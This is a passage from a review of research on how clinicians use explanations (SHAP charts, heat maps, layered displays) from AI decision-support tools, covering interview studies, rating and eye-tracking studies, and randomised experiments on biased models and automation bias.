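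The display has been through only one round of design. After the physicians' session, the researchers made small refinements and dropped the rule, so four physicians in effect decided for the nurses too. In the next version, every explanation will be shorter at first, with the current detail available on request. The researchers also want to rework the scale on the importance chart and spend more effort on the main screen, which both groups valued but for which the researchers had offered few alternatives. Because nurses will probably not open the second screen, they advise against putting anything essential only there. They did not use a standard usability questionnaire, a working model or patient cases, so nobody knows yet whether the display helps clinicians set a ventilator.

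The physicians rejected the rule because it made a complicated model look simple. They feared that inexperienced colleagues would learn unvalidated clinical rules from it. The perfusionists liked decision trees best, although a tree is also a set of rules. They probably differed because clinicians had written the perfusionists' advice and tree together, so the tree showed the actual reasoning rather than an approximation of it. The physicians' objection would apply to the same tree if a developer drew it to imitate a neural network.

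### What clinicians want to know about a score

Another research team showed prototype displays to 15 clinicians with at least five years' experience in critical care. The displays centred on an early-warning score, which estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. After seven interviews, the researchers replaced separate scores for sepsis, breathing and other problems with a single general score for the remaining interviews.

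The researchers sorted the answers into six themes. Clinicians thought the score could be valuable but worried about the data behind it. They wanted to adapt the display to their own role and habits. They found the score most useful for deciding which patient to see first, and wanted to see each patient's circumstances beside it. They disagreed about how much they needed to know about what went into the score, and they wanted a screen they could take in quickly.

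The theme of deciding whom to see first has the clearest consequences for design. A clinician scanning a list of thirty patients wants to know who is getting worse, and one interviewee would pass over a high score if it was falling. The reasons behind a score matter later, when the clinician opens one patient's page, and even then only some are useful. One clinician said, "if age is 95% of the value, I'm not going to change her age". Another wanted to know whether the score accounted for fluids given 15 minutes earlier. Showing when the score was last updated would partly answer that question, whereas a list of contributing factors would not.

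Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians first meet a tool and matter less once they have seen that its predictions are reliable. This is plausible, because a nurse who has answered two hundred sepsis alerts has a fair idea of how often they are right and doesn't need an explanation to judge the system. If the conclusion is correct, a display could show explanations by default to new users and collapse them later.

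But none of the 14 had ever used a decision-support system with AI in it, and each gave a single interview of up to an hour. They were predicting how their needs would change, and no one has followed them to check those predictions. Hiding explanations is also risky because, if the model gets worse after a change in the hospital's laboratory equipment, experienced users will have stopped looking at the screen that might have revealed it.

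In the same interviews, Rahman and colleagues tested how participants responded to conflicting explanations. Different attribution methods can rank the inputs differently for the same prediction, so participants saw the top three factors from each of two methods. In one case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the other method left that sign out of its top three. Participants were largely untroubled by such conflicts as long as the prediction was accurate, which it always was in these scenarios. This tolerance is less reassuring than it sounds, because clinicians on a ward read the explanation before anyone knows whether the prediction is accurate.

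Clinicians also need facts about the model as a whole. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and showed them three standard formats for describing a model. Most of them wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data, and to know how many patients the data included and who had been left out. Several found that the usual performance figure, the area under the curve (AUC), meant little by itself. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. The nurse cannot work out from an AUC of 0.88 how many sepsis cases an alert threshold of 0.30 would miss, or how many of the alerts would be false. The clinicians preferred figures like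 these.

Some of the AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended range, but one clinician objected that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, and that the decision should stay with the doctor. Pop-up warnings were also unpopular, because clinicians already get so many.

### Clinicians thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

In most of these studies, participants commented on a display without making treatment decisions. But in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians made treatment decisions with a working model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the model assigns the patient to one of 750 groups based on the patient's readings. It then selects whichever of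 25 dose combinations has the best estimated survival for that group in past records.

Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real patients from a hospital database. They received no advice for the first patient and a sentence of advice for the second. For the third, they received a sentence of advice and a SHAP chart. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the sentence alone.

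Their decisions barely changed. They chose the same treatment as the system about 42 per cent of the time, whichever version they saw, compared with 33 per cent when they had not seen its advice. The 42 per cent is a poor measure of the system's influence, because in two of the four cases most of the senior physicians who had no advice chose what the system would have recommended.

The recordings were more informative than the percentages. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted or rejected all of it, depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted some part of it every time. The largest group, of twelve, took one part of the advice and changed or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiating. One of them would start with fluids and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient had not responded. A study that recorded only "followed" or "rejected"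 would count that as a rejection, although the clinician did not really disagree.

Clinicians who thought aloud also exposed faults that no change to the display could fix. The developers had divided past fluid doses into equal-sized groups, and since most of those doses were small, the system sometimes recommended 75 millilitres over four hours. One clinician compared this dose to "sprinkling water on her". The SHAP chart showed why the model had put the patient in a particular group, but not why that group should get fluids. One clinician asked why a low level of urea, a waste product in the blood, was a reason for fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart didn't explain this, and the clinician went against the advice.

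Clinicians rated the cases as harder when they had more to read. The version with ranked treatments scored 1.08 points higher for difficulty than the version without AI. The extra information may well have added to their cognitive load, as the researchers suggest, but the study can't establish this. Although the patients came in random order, the versions always went from least information to most, so clinicians saw the ranked treatments last, when they were more tired. The fixed order could also have raised or lowered the usefulness ratings.

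### Design choices that recur

The most common idea is the layered display, which shows a little information at first and more on request. The ventilation team built one, and participants in the interviews by Rahman and by Mingels asked for something similar. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) found the same wish in four of the 16 studies they reviewed in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, although two of the four concerned the same tool. Clinicians want layers because their time is limited. A nurse with a minute to spare can act on the top layer, and a doctor who doubts the score can look further without adding detail to the nurse's screen.

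Splitting an explanation into layers adds clicks. *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool* compared two dashboards for peripheral artery disease with 12 clinicians, one with tabs and one with the patient's information on a single page. Eight of the 12 wanted fewer clicks. Since many people will never open the second layer, the top one has to contain whatever could change the decision. For the ward patient, the top layer might read "Sepsis risk 38%, up from 22% four hours ago. Lactate 3.4, taken at 06:10", with the attribution bars behind a button.

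That line includes a trend because a single score does not show whether a patient is deteriorating or recovering. Rahman's participants wanted trends in breathing rate and blood pressure for the same reason, and had little use for facts such as length of stay. The line gives the risk as a whole number because a clinician in the 2026 review objected that 58.6 per cent implied a precision that might have no evidence behind it.

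Views for different roles are harder to design. Nurses and physicians use the same information differently, so they may need different screens. But a ward nurse may have to phone the physician about an alert, and the call will be easier if both are looking at the same display. A layered display is a compromise in which everyone sees the same top layer and chooses how much more detail to open. Jung and colleagues leave open whether this will be enough or whether nurses and physicians will need separate displays.

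Clinicians also like to see the patient's history and test results beside the explanation, since otherwise they have to look them up. But this layout can mislead them. In one project in the 2026 review, physicians saw vital signs and laboratory values next to a severity score for a chest X-ray and wrongly assumed that the score included them. A border and a label would probably have prevented this mistake.

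In eight of the 16 studies, clinicians wanted information they could act on, and some asked for the factors that treatment could change. A designer could meet this request by sorting the attribution bars into "modifiable" and "fixed", but the label "modifiable" would make it easy to mistake an attribution for a cause. Van Dort and colleagues note that most of the models and explanations were not designed for this use. A display that recommends an action needs evidence about that action, which a risk model doesn't contain.

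### How far to trust the method

The results of co-design depend on which clinicians take part. Mingels invited 26 clinicians and 18 did not take part, including eight who lacked the time and for whom a quick display matters most. The perfusionists were unpaid volunteers, and Seelam and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be unusually favourable towards AI. Teams also tend to choose experienced staff. For *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, the researchers interviewed six specialists and deliberately avoided newly trained ones. Yet two of Rahman's participants thought that junior staff need explanations most.

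Small usability tests can find common problems but often miss rare ones. If a button confuses one user in three, the chance that at least one of five testers will have trouble with it is about 87 per cent (1 − (2/3)⁵). If one nurse in twenty misreads a log-odds bar as percentage points, the chance that five testers will expose the problem is only about 23 per cent, yet a large ward is likely to have such a nurse. Measuring preferences takes even larger samples. If intensive care nurses as a whole were evenly split between the brief and the detailed list of inputs, four nurses choosing independently would all pick the brief list one time in 16. These four discussed the choice first, which made agreement more likely.

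Few teams involve clinicians throughout development. In the 2025 review by Van Dort and colleagues, only four of the 11 projects consulted clinicians both before the design began and at several points during development, and two of those four had just two participants at the start. The true number may be somewhat higher, since teams don't always publish their early work. A team that first shows clinicians a finished-looking prototype can learn which chart they prefer, but is much less likely to learn that they wanted a sorted patient list instead of a chart.

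The most serious limitation of these sessions is that participants hardly ever see wrong advice. Seelam's advice came from experts, Rahman's predictions were all correct, and the ventilation mock-up had no patients. Sivaraman's clinicians did see questionable advice, but nobody knows what the right treatment was for those patients. So a team can carefully design a display that everyone likes without knowing whether it reduces overreliance. Preference is a weak guide to this because ratings often don't match behaviour, as in the forcing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

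One clinician in the early-warning interviews suspected that most colleagues' opinions about displays had no basis in data, and wanted studies to decide the layout. Deciding it that way requires a vignette experiment or a trial. Researchers designed one display, for trauma care, with physicians and then tested it experimentally.

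## Ratings, workload scores and eye tracking

In most evaluations of explanation displays, clinicians try a display on a few cases, then rate how much they trust it, how clear it is or how hard they had to work. Some researchers also record behaviour, such as how long clinicians take and where they look. Ratings are useful because staff will probably ignore a display they dislike. But higher trust doesn't mean better decisions, and where researchers measured both ratings and behaviour, the two often didn't match.

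### Charts, text and clinical interpretation

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases with advice in three formats: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with both the chart and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers balanced the order of the formats across clinicians.

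The clinicians decided once before they saw the advice and again afterwards, so the researchers could measure acceptance as the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, sees advice to order four and settles on three, the weight is 0.5.

| Average | Result only | Result and SHAP chart | Result, SHAP chart and clinical interpretation |
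|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose with each addition. Senior doctors changed most, with the weight they gave the advice rising from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.73 with the fullest format. People did not find the extra material burdensome, and rated all three formats about 2 out of 5 for being "unnecessarily complex".

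These results are good news for a hospital that wants staff to use its system, but they don't show whether patients would get the right amount of blood. All four measures could rise in the same way if a system led surgeons to order too much. The clinical interpretation always came with the SHAP chart, so the figures also don't show whether clinicians still needed the chart once they had the interpretation.

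The clinicians may also have liked the interpretation partly because it was text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1 in experiments with medical students and members of the public. Occlusion-1 is a simpler method that removes one input at a time and records how the prediction changes. Participants said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. They concluded that participants were mostly responding to the text rather than the method.

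*Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* reports a similar preference. Participants rated plain-language explanations of SHAP results 8.09 for clarity, compared with 6.39 for a baseline system that showed the raw output. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Clinicians can like charts they don't fully understand. The cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised SHAP charts for giving a quick overview, although one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Another approved of a chart because its top factor was the one the clinician would have guessed, but that is a poor test of whether the prediction is right.

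People may judge an explanation less favourably when asked what they could do with it than when asked whether they like it. In interviews about a system for the early detection of cachexia, a wasting syndrome, most clinicians considered explainability essential. After seeing the SHAP explanation, however, only a minority, all specialists in nuclear medicine, said they could use its features in a meaningful way, while the clinicians who see the patients could not.

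Some published ratings come from very few people. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper sensibly treats these scores as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of clinical benefit.

### What a rise in trust is worth

In the blood-product study, trust scores alone would not have shown that surgical and emergency clinicians responded differently to the fullest format. Among clinicians from surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the fullest format, about as much as for everyone else. But their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change small enough to be due to chance, while in emergency departments it rose from 0.43 to 0.83.

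In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) measured trust, confidence and accuracy together. Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look like an ordinary mole, or nevus. Their AI system searches a magnified image of the skin for features that dermatologists already use, such as white lines or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names and outlines the features on the image.

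In the study's three phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation.

| | No system | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas recognised and the share of moles recognised. Most of the improvement came from the diagnosis itself. The explanation added a further 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Clinicians also followed wrong advice somewhat more often when it came with an explanation, as the persuasion account predicts. But this estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence, with a 95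 per cent interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9.

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5 per cent and confidence by 12.3 per cent, but the average ratings for both rose by less than 4 per cent. Trust went from about 6.7 to 7.0, and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8. The researchers probably got the higher figures by calculating a percentage change for each image and then averaging the percentages. This method can exaggerate a change. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes of +100 and −50 per cent average +25 per cent, although the average rating is still 3.

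Trust depended far more on whether the system agreed with the clinician than on explanations. The average trust rating was 7.55 when the two diagnoses matched and 4.80 when they didn't, a difference more than ten times as large as the one associated with explanations. In the last phase, the display also showed how certain the system was, but clinicians trusted its confident and uncertain predictions about equally, with average ratings of 6.95 and 6.96. If they had used that information to decide how far to rely on each prediction, they should have rated the uncertain ones lower.

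Clinicians can also agree with a lot of wrong advice when shown explanations. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, about patients who had come to the emergency department with COVID-19. A model predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could be treated at home. Each clinician saw ten cases, with three explanations per case: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on one another.

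The clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of their 100 answers, although they knew that some predictions were wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which half the predictions were wrong, so at most 50 of those agreements can have been with correct predictions. The clinicians must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72 per cent.

There are reasons to be careful about reading this result as severe overreliance. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done with the patient during the pandemic, and many of these cases were probably borderline. The five correct predictions always came first, so the clinicians had reason to trust the system by the time it made mistakes. They also didn't record their own decision before seeing the prediction. Most importantly, nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so it is unclear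 whether the explanations raised the 86 per cent, lowered it or had no effect.

Attitudes to AI did not reliably predict behaviour in this small group. The two clinicians who described themselves as sceptical agreed with the system 90 per cent of the time. The three who knew something about AI agreed least, 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

### Eye movements and reading time

A second melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), tracked where dermatologists looked. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with the AI system's diagnosis and later with its explanation too. The study counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. About two-thirds of the participants used an ordinary webcam, and the rest wore a dedicated eye tracker.

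| Average fixations per image | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation | Added viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the system | 14.2 | 16.7 | 0.8 seconds |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 | 1.0 seconds |

The last column shows the number of extra fixations multiplied by their average length, 309 milliseconds. The webcams recorded only about 40 to 60 per cent as many fixations as the dedicated device, so the true extra viewing time may be slightly higher. Using data from the dedicated device alone, it is 1.0 to 1.2 seconds.

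Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, or one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images. Each extra correct diagnosis took about half a minute of additional looking, compared with over an hour of reading in the earlier invented example. If the melanoma result is right, explanations of this kind are well worth the extra time.

They might be, because the display gave only the feature the system was most confident about, in one sentence, with an outline on the image the dermatologist was already examining. Anyone trained to recognise that feature can check for it inside the outline. This is close to the maze with the path drawn on it, and unlike a sepsis score, where nothing on the screen can confirm the prediction. In the earlier melanoma study, the display showed every feature the system had detected, including doubtful ones, and clinicians had to rate their trust and confidence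 as well as make a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this larger amount of information may have confused people. But the newer system was also more accurate, so the two studies differ in too many ways to credit the shorter explanations.

The main problem, as in the earlier study, is that the explanations always came in the second phase. The dermatologists saw the same 16 images in the same sequence, an average of three weeks after the first phase. The researchers didn't tell them the images were repeats, and cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. But practice could still have helped, since the dermatologists had already done the task once and knew what to expect from the system. The improvement of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist, which practice could easily produce.

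The fixation counts are also an ambiguous measure of cognitive load. A display with a sentence and an outline gives people more to look at, so they would probably make more fixations even if they found the task easier. The comparison between agreement and disagreement is clearer because the screen contains the same kind of material in both cases. Disagreeing with the system came with five or six more fixations per image, about twice the increase that came with the explanation. But difficult images probably cause both more disagreement and more looking, so disagreement may not explain all the extra effort.

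More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, as cognitive load theory would predict. Experience made no clear difference to their gain in accuracy with explanations, although in the earlier study clinicians with more experience of these images had gained slightly more. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues also tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which belongs with the simulation experiments.

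A chart that sits apart from the evidence takes longer to read. Two clinicians in the COVID-19 study were recorded thinking aloud, to measure how long they spent on each explanation. Bergomi and colleagues found that both spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP chart, 20 to 30 on the Bayesian network and over 30 on the decision tree. Silent reading would probably be quicker, because talking slows people down, but even half of 17 seconds is a long time for a nurse who has a minute for the whole alert.

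The clinicians in that study liked SHAP best overall and read it fastest. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72 per cent of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44 per cent of the time and the tree 36 per cent. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors keep in their heads. The researchers worry that an easy chart may encourage people to accept predictions without much thought, while a tree that takes more effort may make them reason. The worry is reasonable, but the study couldn't test it because the clinicians stated their agreement only after seeing all three explanations.

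### Adding detail in stages

If one short explanation takes an extra second, a designer might want to add several. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images in each of five stages, the first without an AI system. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report ratings of mental demand and stress from what appears to be the same experiment. The table gives the papers' statistical estimates for the four stages with a system.

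| What the display contained | Correct | Trust | Mental demand | Stress | Time per image, compared with diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.03 | 1.71 | 1.07 | – |
| Added: probability of each diagnosis | 74.1% | 2.98 | 1.68 | 1.29 | +21% |
| Added: location of the suspected tumour | 66.3% | 3.09 | 1.54 | 1.46 | +3% |
| Added: areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.29 | +55% |

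Accuracy was about 7 points lower at the two most detailed stages than with the diagnosis alone, and these differences were statistically significant. Stress rose significantly only when the tumour's location first appeared. Decision time rose significantly only at the last stage, where clinicians also found the system harder to understand. Trust and mental demand hardly changed, so measuring only those two would have missed these problems. Mental demand was rated with a single question based on the NASA-TLX.

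Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so part of the 7-point fall in accuracy may be due to fatigue or to the later images being harder. The fall amounts to less than one image in ten per clinician. In the melanoma studies, the fixed order probably made the explanations look more helpful than they were, because people improve with practice. Here it may have made them look less helpful, because people who have already judged 30 or 40 images online are likely to be tired or bored. Practice and fatigue could both affect accuracy in all these studies, so the fixed order makes their results harder to interpret.

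The results on confidence scores need more caution. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, high confidence scores substantially increased trust but led to overreliance and lower accuracy. But in the results section, trust rose by only 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = 0.169, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect).

The claim about accuracy may rest on a misprint. The paper reports a significant fall of 1.5 percentage points for high-confidence predictions (p = 0.020) and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points for low-confidence predictions (p = 0.675). If both p-values were right, the low-confidence estimate would be about thirty times less precise than the high-confidence one, but for trust and agreement the two estimates are about equally precise. The two p-values look as though they have been swapped. If so, accuracy was lower when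 the system was unsure. That isn't evidence of overreliance on confident advice, because an image hard for the system is probably hard for a radiologist too.

Rezaeian and colleagues found that when the ultrasound system's confidence was below 90 per cent, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. In the first melanoma study, clinicians did not trust uncertain predictions any less. The ultrasound system's percentages for each diagnosis may be easier to act on than the melanoma display's presentation of certainty, although harder images could also explain why clinicians were slower and less trusting when the ultrasound system's confidence was low.

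### Workload compared with what?

Workload can also be lower when a system provides explanations. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, evaluated AICare, a system for assessing patients with long records. It plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors that most influenced the prediction, compares the patient with others, and uses a language model to write a short summary. Sixteen participants, from medical students to chief physicians, each assessed ten patients, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the record. Some started with AICare and others with the plain summary. The kidney specialists estimated the risk of death within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth.

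NASA-TLX workload scores were significantly lower with AICare, and confidence was significantly higher. Accuracy was about the same, but with five patients per participant in each condition, the study could have detected only a large difference. Participants rated the usefulness of AICare's features at 80 out of 100 on average, but gave the whole system only 64 on the System Usability Scale. They rated the chart of risk over time most useful, which matches what clinicians had asked for in design interviews.

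The fall in workload doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that explanations add load, because Zhu and colleagues compared a complete system with no AI. A chart of blood results from dozens of visits could reduce workload by making trends easier to find than in a table, even without a prediction. The explanations might also have reduced the workload, or they might have added a little to it while the charts reduced it by much more. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test a version of AICare with the predictions and patient charts but without the list of factors and the written summary.

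Workload and task time didn't change together either. Total task time did not differ significantly between the two conditions, although senior clinicians took slightly longer with AICare. In screen recordings, they interacted with it more than junior clinicians did, and the researchers describe them as testing the system's reasoning. Junior clinicians used it more to structure their own analysis. The extra time could be a good sign for senior clinicians if their checking catches errors.

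Clinicians' expectations about time can't replace measurements of it. In one evaluation, 11 ophthalmologists who had just tried a decision-support display gave it a usability score of nearly 82 and felt that it would make them more efficient. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) directly investigates how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, as well as their accuracy, their perceptions and how the system fits into their work.

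### Which designs isolate the explanation

To measure what an explanation does, researchers need two conditions that differ in the explanation and nothing else. Few of these studies come close.

| Study | What people compared | Order | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* | Advice alone, with a chart, and with a chart and interpretation | Balanced | A liking for text |
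| Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians | Diagnosis with and without explanation | Explanation always last | Practice; the added display of certainty |
| Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists | Diagnosis with and without explanation | Explanation always last | Practice |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Four levels of detail | Least to most detail | Fatigue; harder images |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole system and no AI | Balanced | Any other part of the system |
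| Bergomi and colleagues | Three explanations of each case | Random | No condition without explanations |

Balancing the order of the conditions is an easy way to correct for practice. Suppose that explanations add 1 percentage point to accuracy and that practice adds 2 points to whichever condition comes second. Dermatologists who start without explanations and score 80 per cent will then score 83 per cent with them, so explanations appear to raise accuracy by 3 points. Those who start with explanations will score 81 per cent, then 82 per cent without them, so explanations appear to lower accuracy by 1 point. If half the group follows each order, the average of +3 and −1 is 1 point, which is the true effect.

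Testing the same clinicians with and then without explanations works only if they don't carry over what they have learned. A dermatologist who has read about white lines in 16 images may keep looking for them after the explanations disappear, which would make the explanations seem less useful than they are. Randomly assigning clinicians to see explanations throughout or not at all avoids this problem, but it needs more participants because it compares different people.

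Studies in this area tend to have too few participants. Typical samples in the review by Gambetti and colleagues were below 25 clinicians. In the eye-tracking study, the average improvement was 0.29 times the standard deviation of improvement between dermatologists. A study of 25 people, each compared with themselves, would find a significant difference of that size less than a third of the time. It would need about 95 people for an 80 per cent chance. The 25 dermatologists who wore the dedicated device improved by 2.3 points, but the result was not significant.

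Changes in trust are much easier to detect than changes in accuracy. In the blood-product study, trust scores rose by more than the usual spread between clinicians, and a study of 25 people would almost never miss a change that large. Small studies will therefore tend to find that explanations raise trust but make no clear difference to accuracy, even if both effects are real. They will miss small harms to accuracy as often as small benefits.

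This probably helps to explain why Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations usually raise trust and often raise cognitive load. In a systematic review of trust, most studies also pointed to an increase, but three found no significant effect, and in two others explanations could raise or lower trust depending on how complex and coherent they were. The general finding on trust is therefore believable, but it doesn't show much about whether clinicians trust the right predictions. To test that, researchers have to know which advice was wrong and compare people who saw it explained with people who did not.

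## Randomised experiments with heat maps and marked images

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan made this comparison in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs cannot meet the body's needs. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

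### A deliberately biased model

The researchers first measured the clinicians' accuracy without AI on two cases. In the next six cases, a model scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

In three of those six cases, one of the scores came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three such models, and each clinician saw scores from only one. The first always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. The second always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high COPD score if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

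Without AI, clinicians got 73.0 per cent of the diagnoses right. The table shows the change in accuracy from this baseline in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | Scores alone | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Under the biased model, clinicians with heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than clinicians without them (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding). The interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps may have reduced accuracy slightly, made no difference, or recovered as much as 7.2 of the 11.3 lost points, nearly two-thirds. At the usual level of confidence, the interval rules out both a full recovery and a harm as large as the 4.9 points that Khanna and colleagues found with written explanations of wrong advice,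 although they measured accuracy differently.

The experiment establishes that a hospital can't rely on heat maps to undo the damage from a biased model, but "heat maps did not help" is a little too strong. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model is no more certain, since the two intervals in that row share about two-thirds of their width.

A hospital would see both good and bad predictions. If the averages are taken at face value, the scores alone stop being useful once about 20 per cent of cases get biased predictions, because the gain from good predictions (2.9 × 0.80) then roughly equals the loss from biased ones (11.3 × 0.20). With heat maps, the figure is about 33 per cent. With or without heat maps, a model that fails for one large group of patients can easily do more harm than good.

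### What the warning looked like

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of the heat maps. On the first, from the standard model, yellow covers the lung of a patient who has pneumonia. On the second, from the model that responded to age, the colour lies over the collar bones, ribs and spine, because bones lose density with age. The second patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Michael Sjoding, one of the senior researchers, explains in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the colour lay on body fat for the heart failure model.

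Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these maps were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly identify as not having it, as one would expect with models that always reported disease.

Clinicians probably missed the warning partly because they weren't looking for it. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67 per cent of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which gave them few chances to notice a pattern such as the model diagnosing pneumonia whenever the patient is old.

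The heat map is also harder to act on than it looks. Colour on the spine means the score has little to do with the lungs, but a breathless 84-year-old may still have pneumonia. The right response is to disregard the score and return to one's own diagnosis, which is difficult after reading "pneumonia 92". A clinician used to blurry heat maps might also mistake the colour on the spine for imprecise drawing.

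This experiment could not expose another gap in the display, which showed a heat map only if the score was above 50. If a model missed a pneumonia and gave it a score of 12, there would be no map to look at.

These results come from an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average, and no real patients were involved. The use of home computers may also have affected the results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with radiographers and students, mentions personal devices when discussing why accuracy was lower than expected.

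### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't spot bad predictions, the software could hide them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses, but without heat maps. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. Clinicians read that the model "defers to you" in place of each withheld score.

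| Decisions where the prediction was wrong (or withheld) | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia score as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, even though they had all ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. They may also have thought more about the diagnoses that still had scores.

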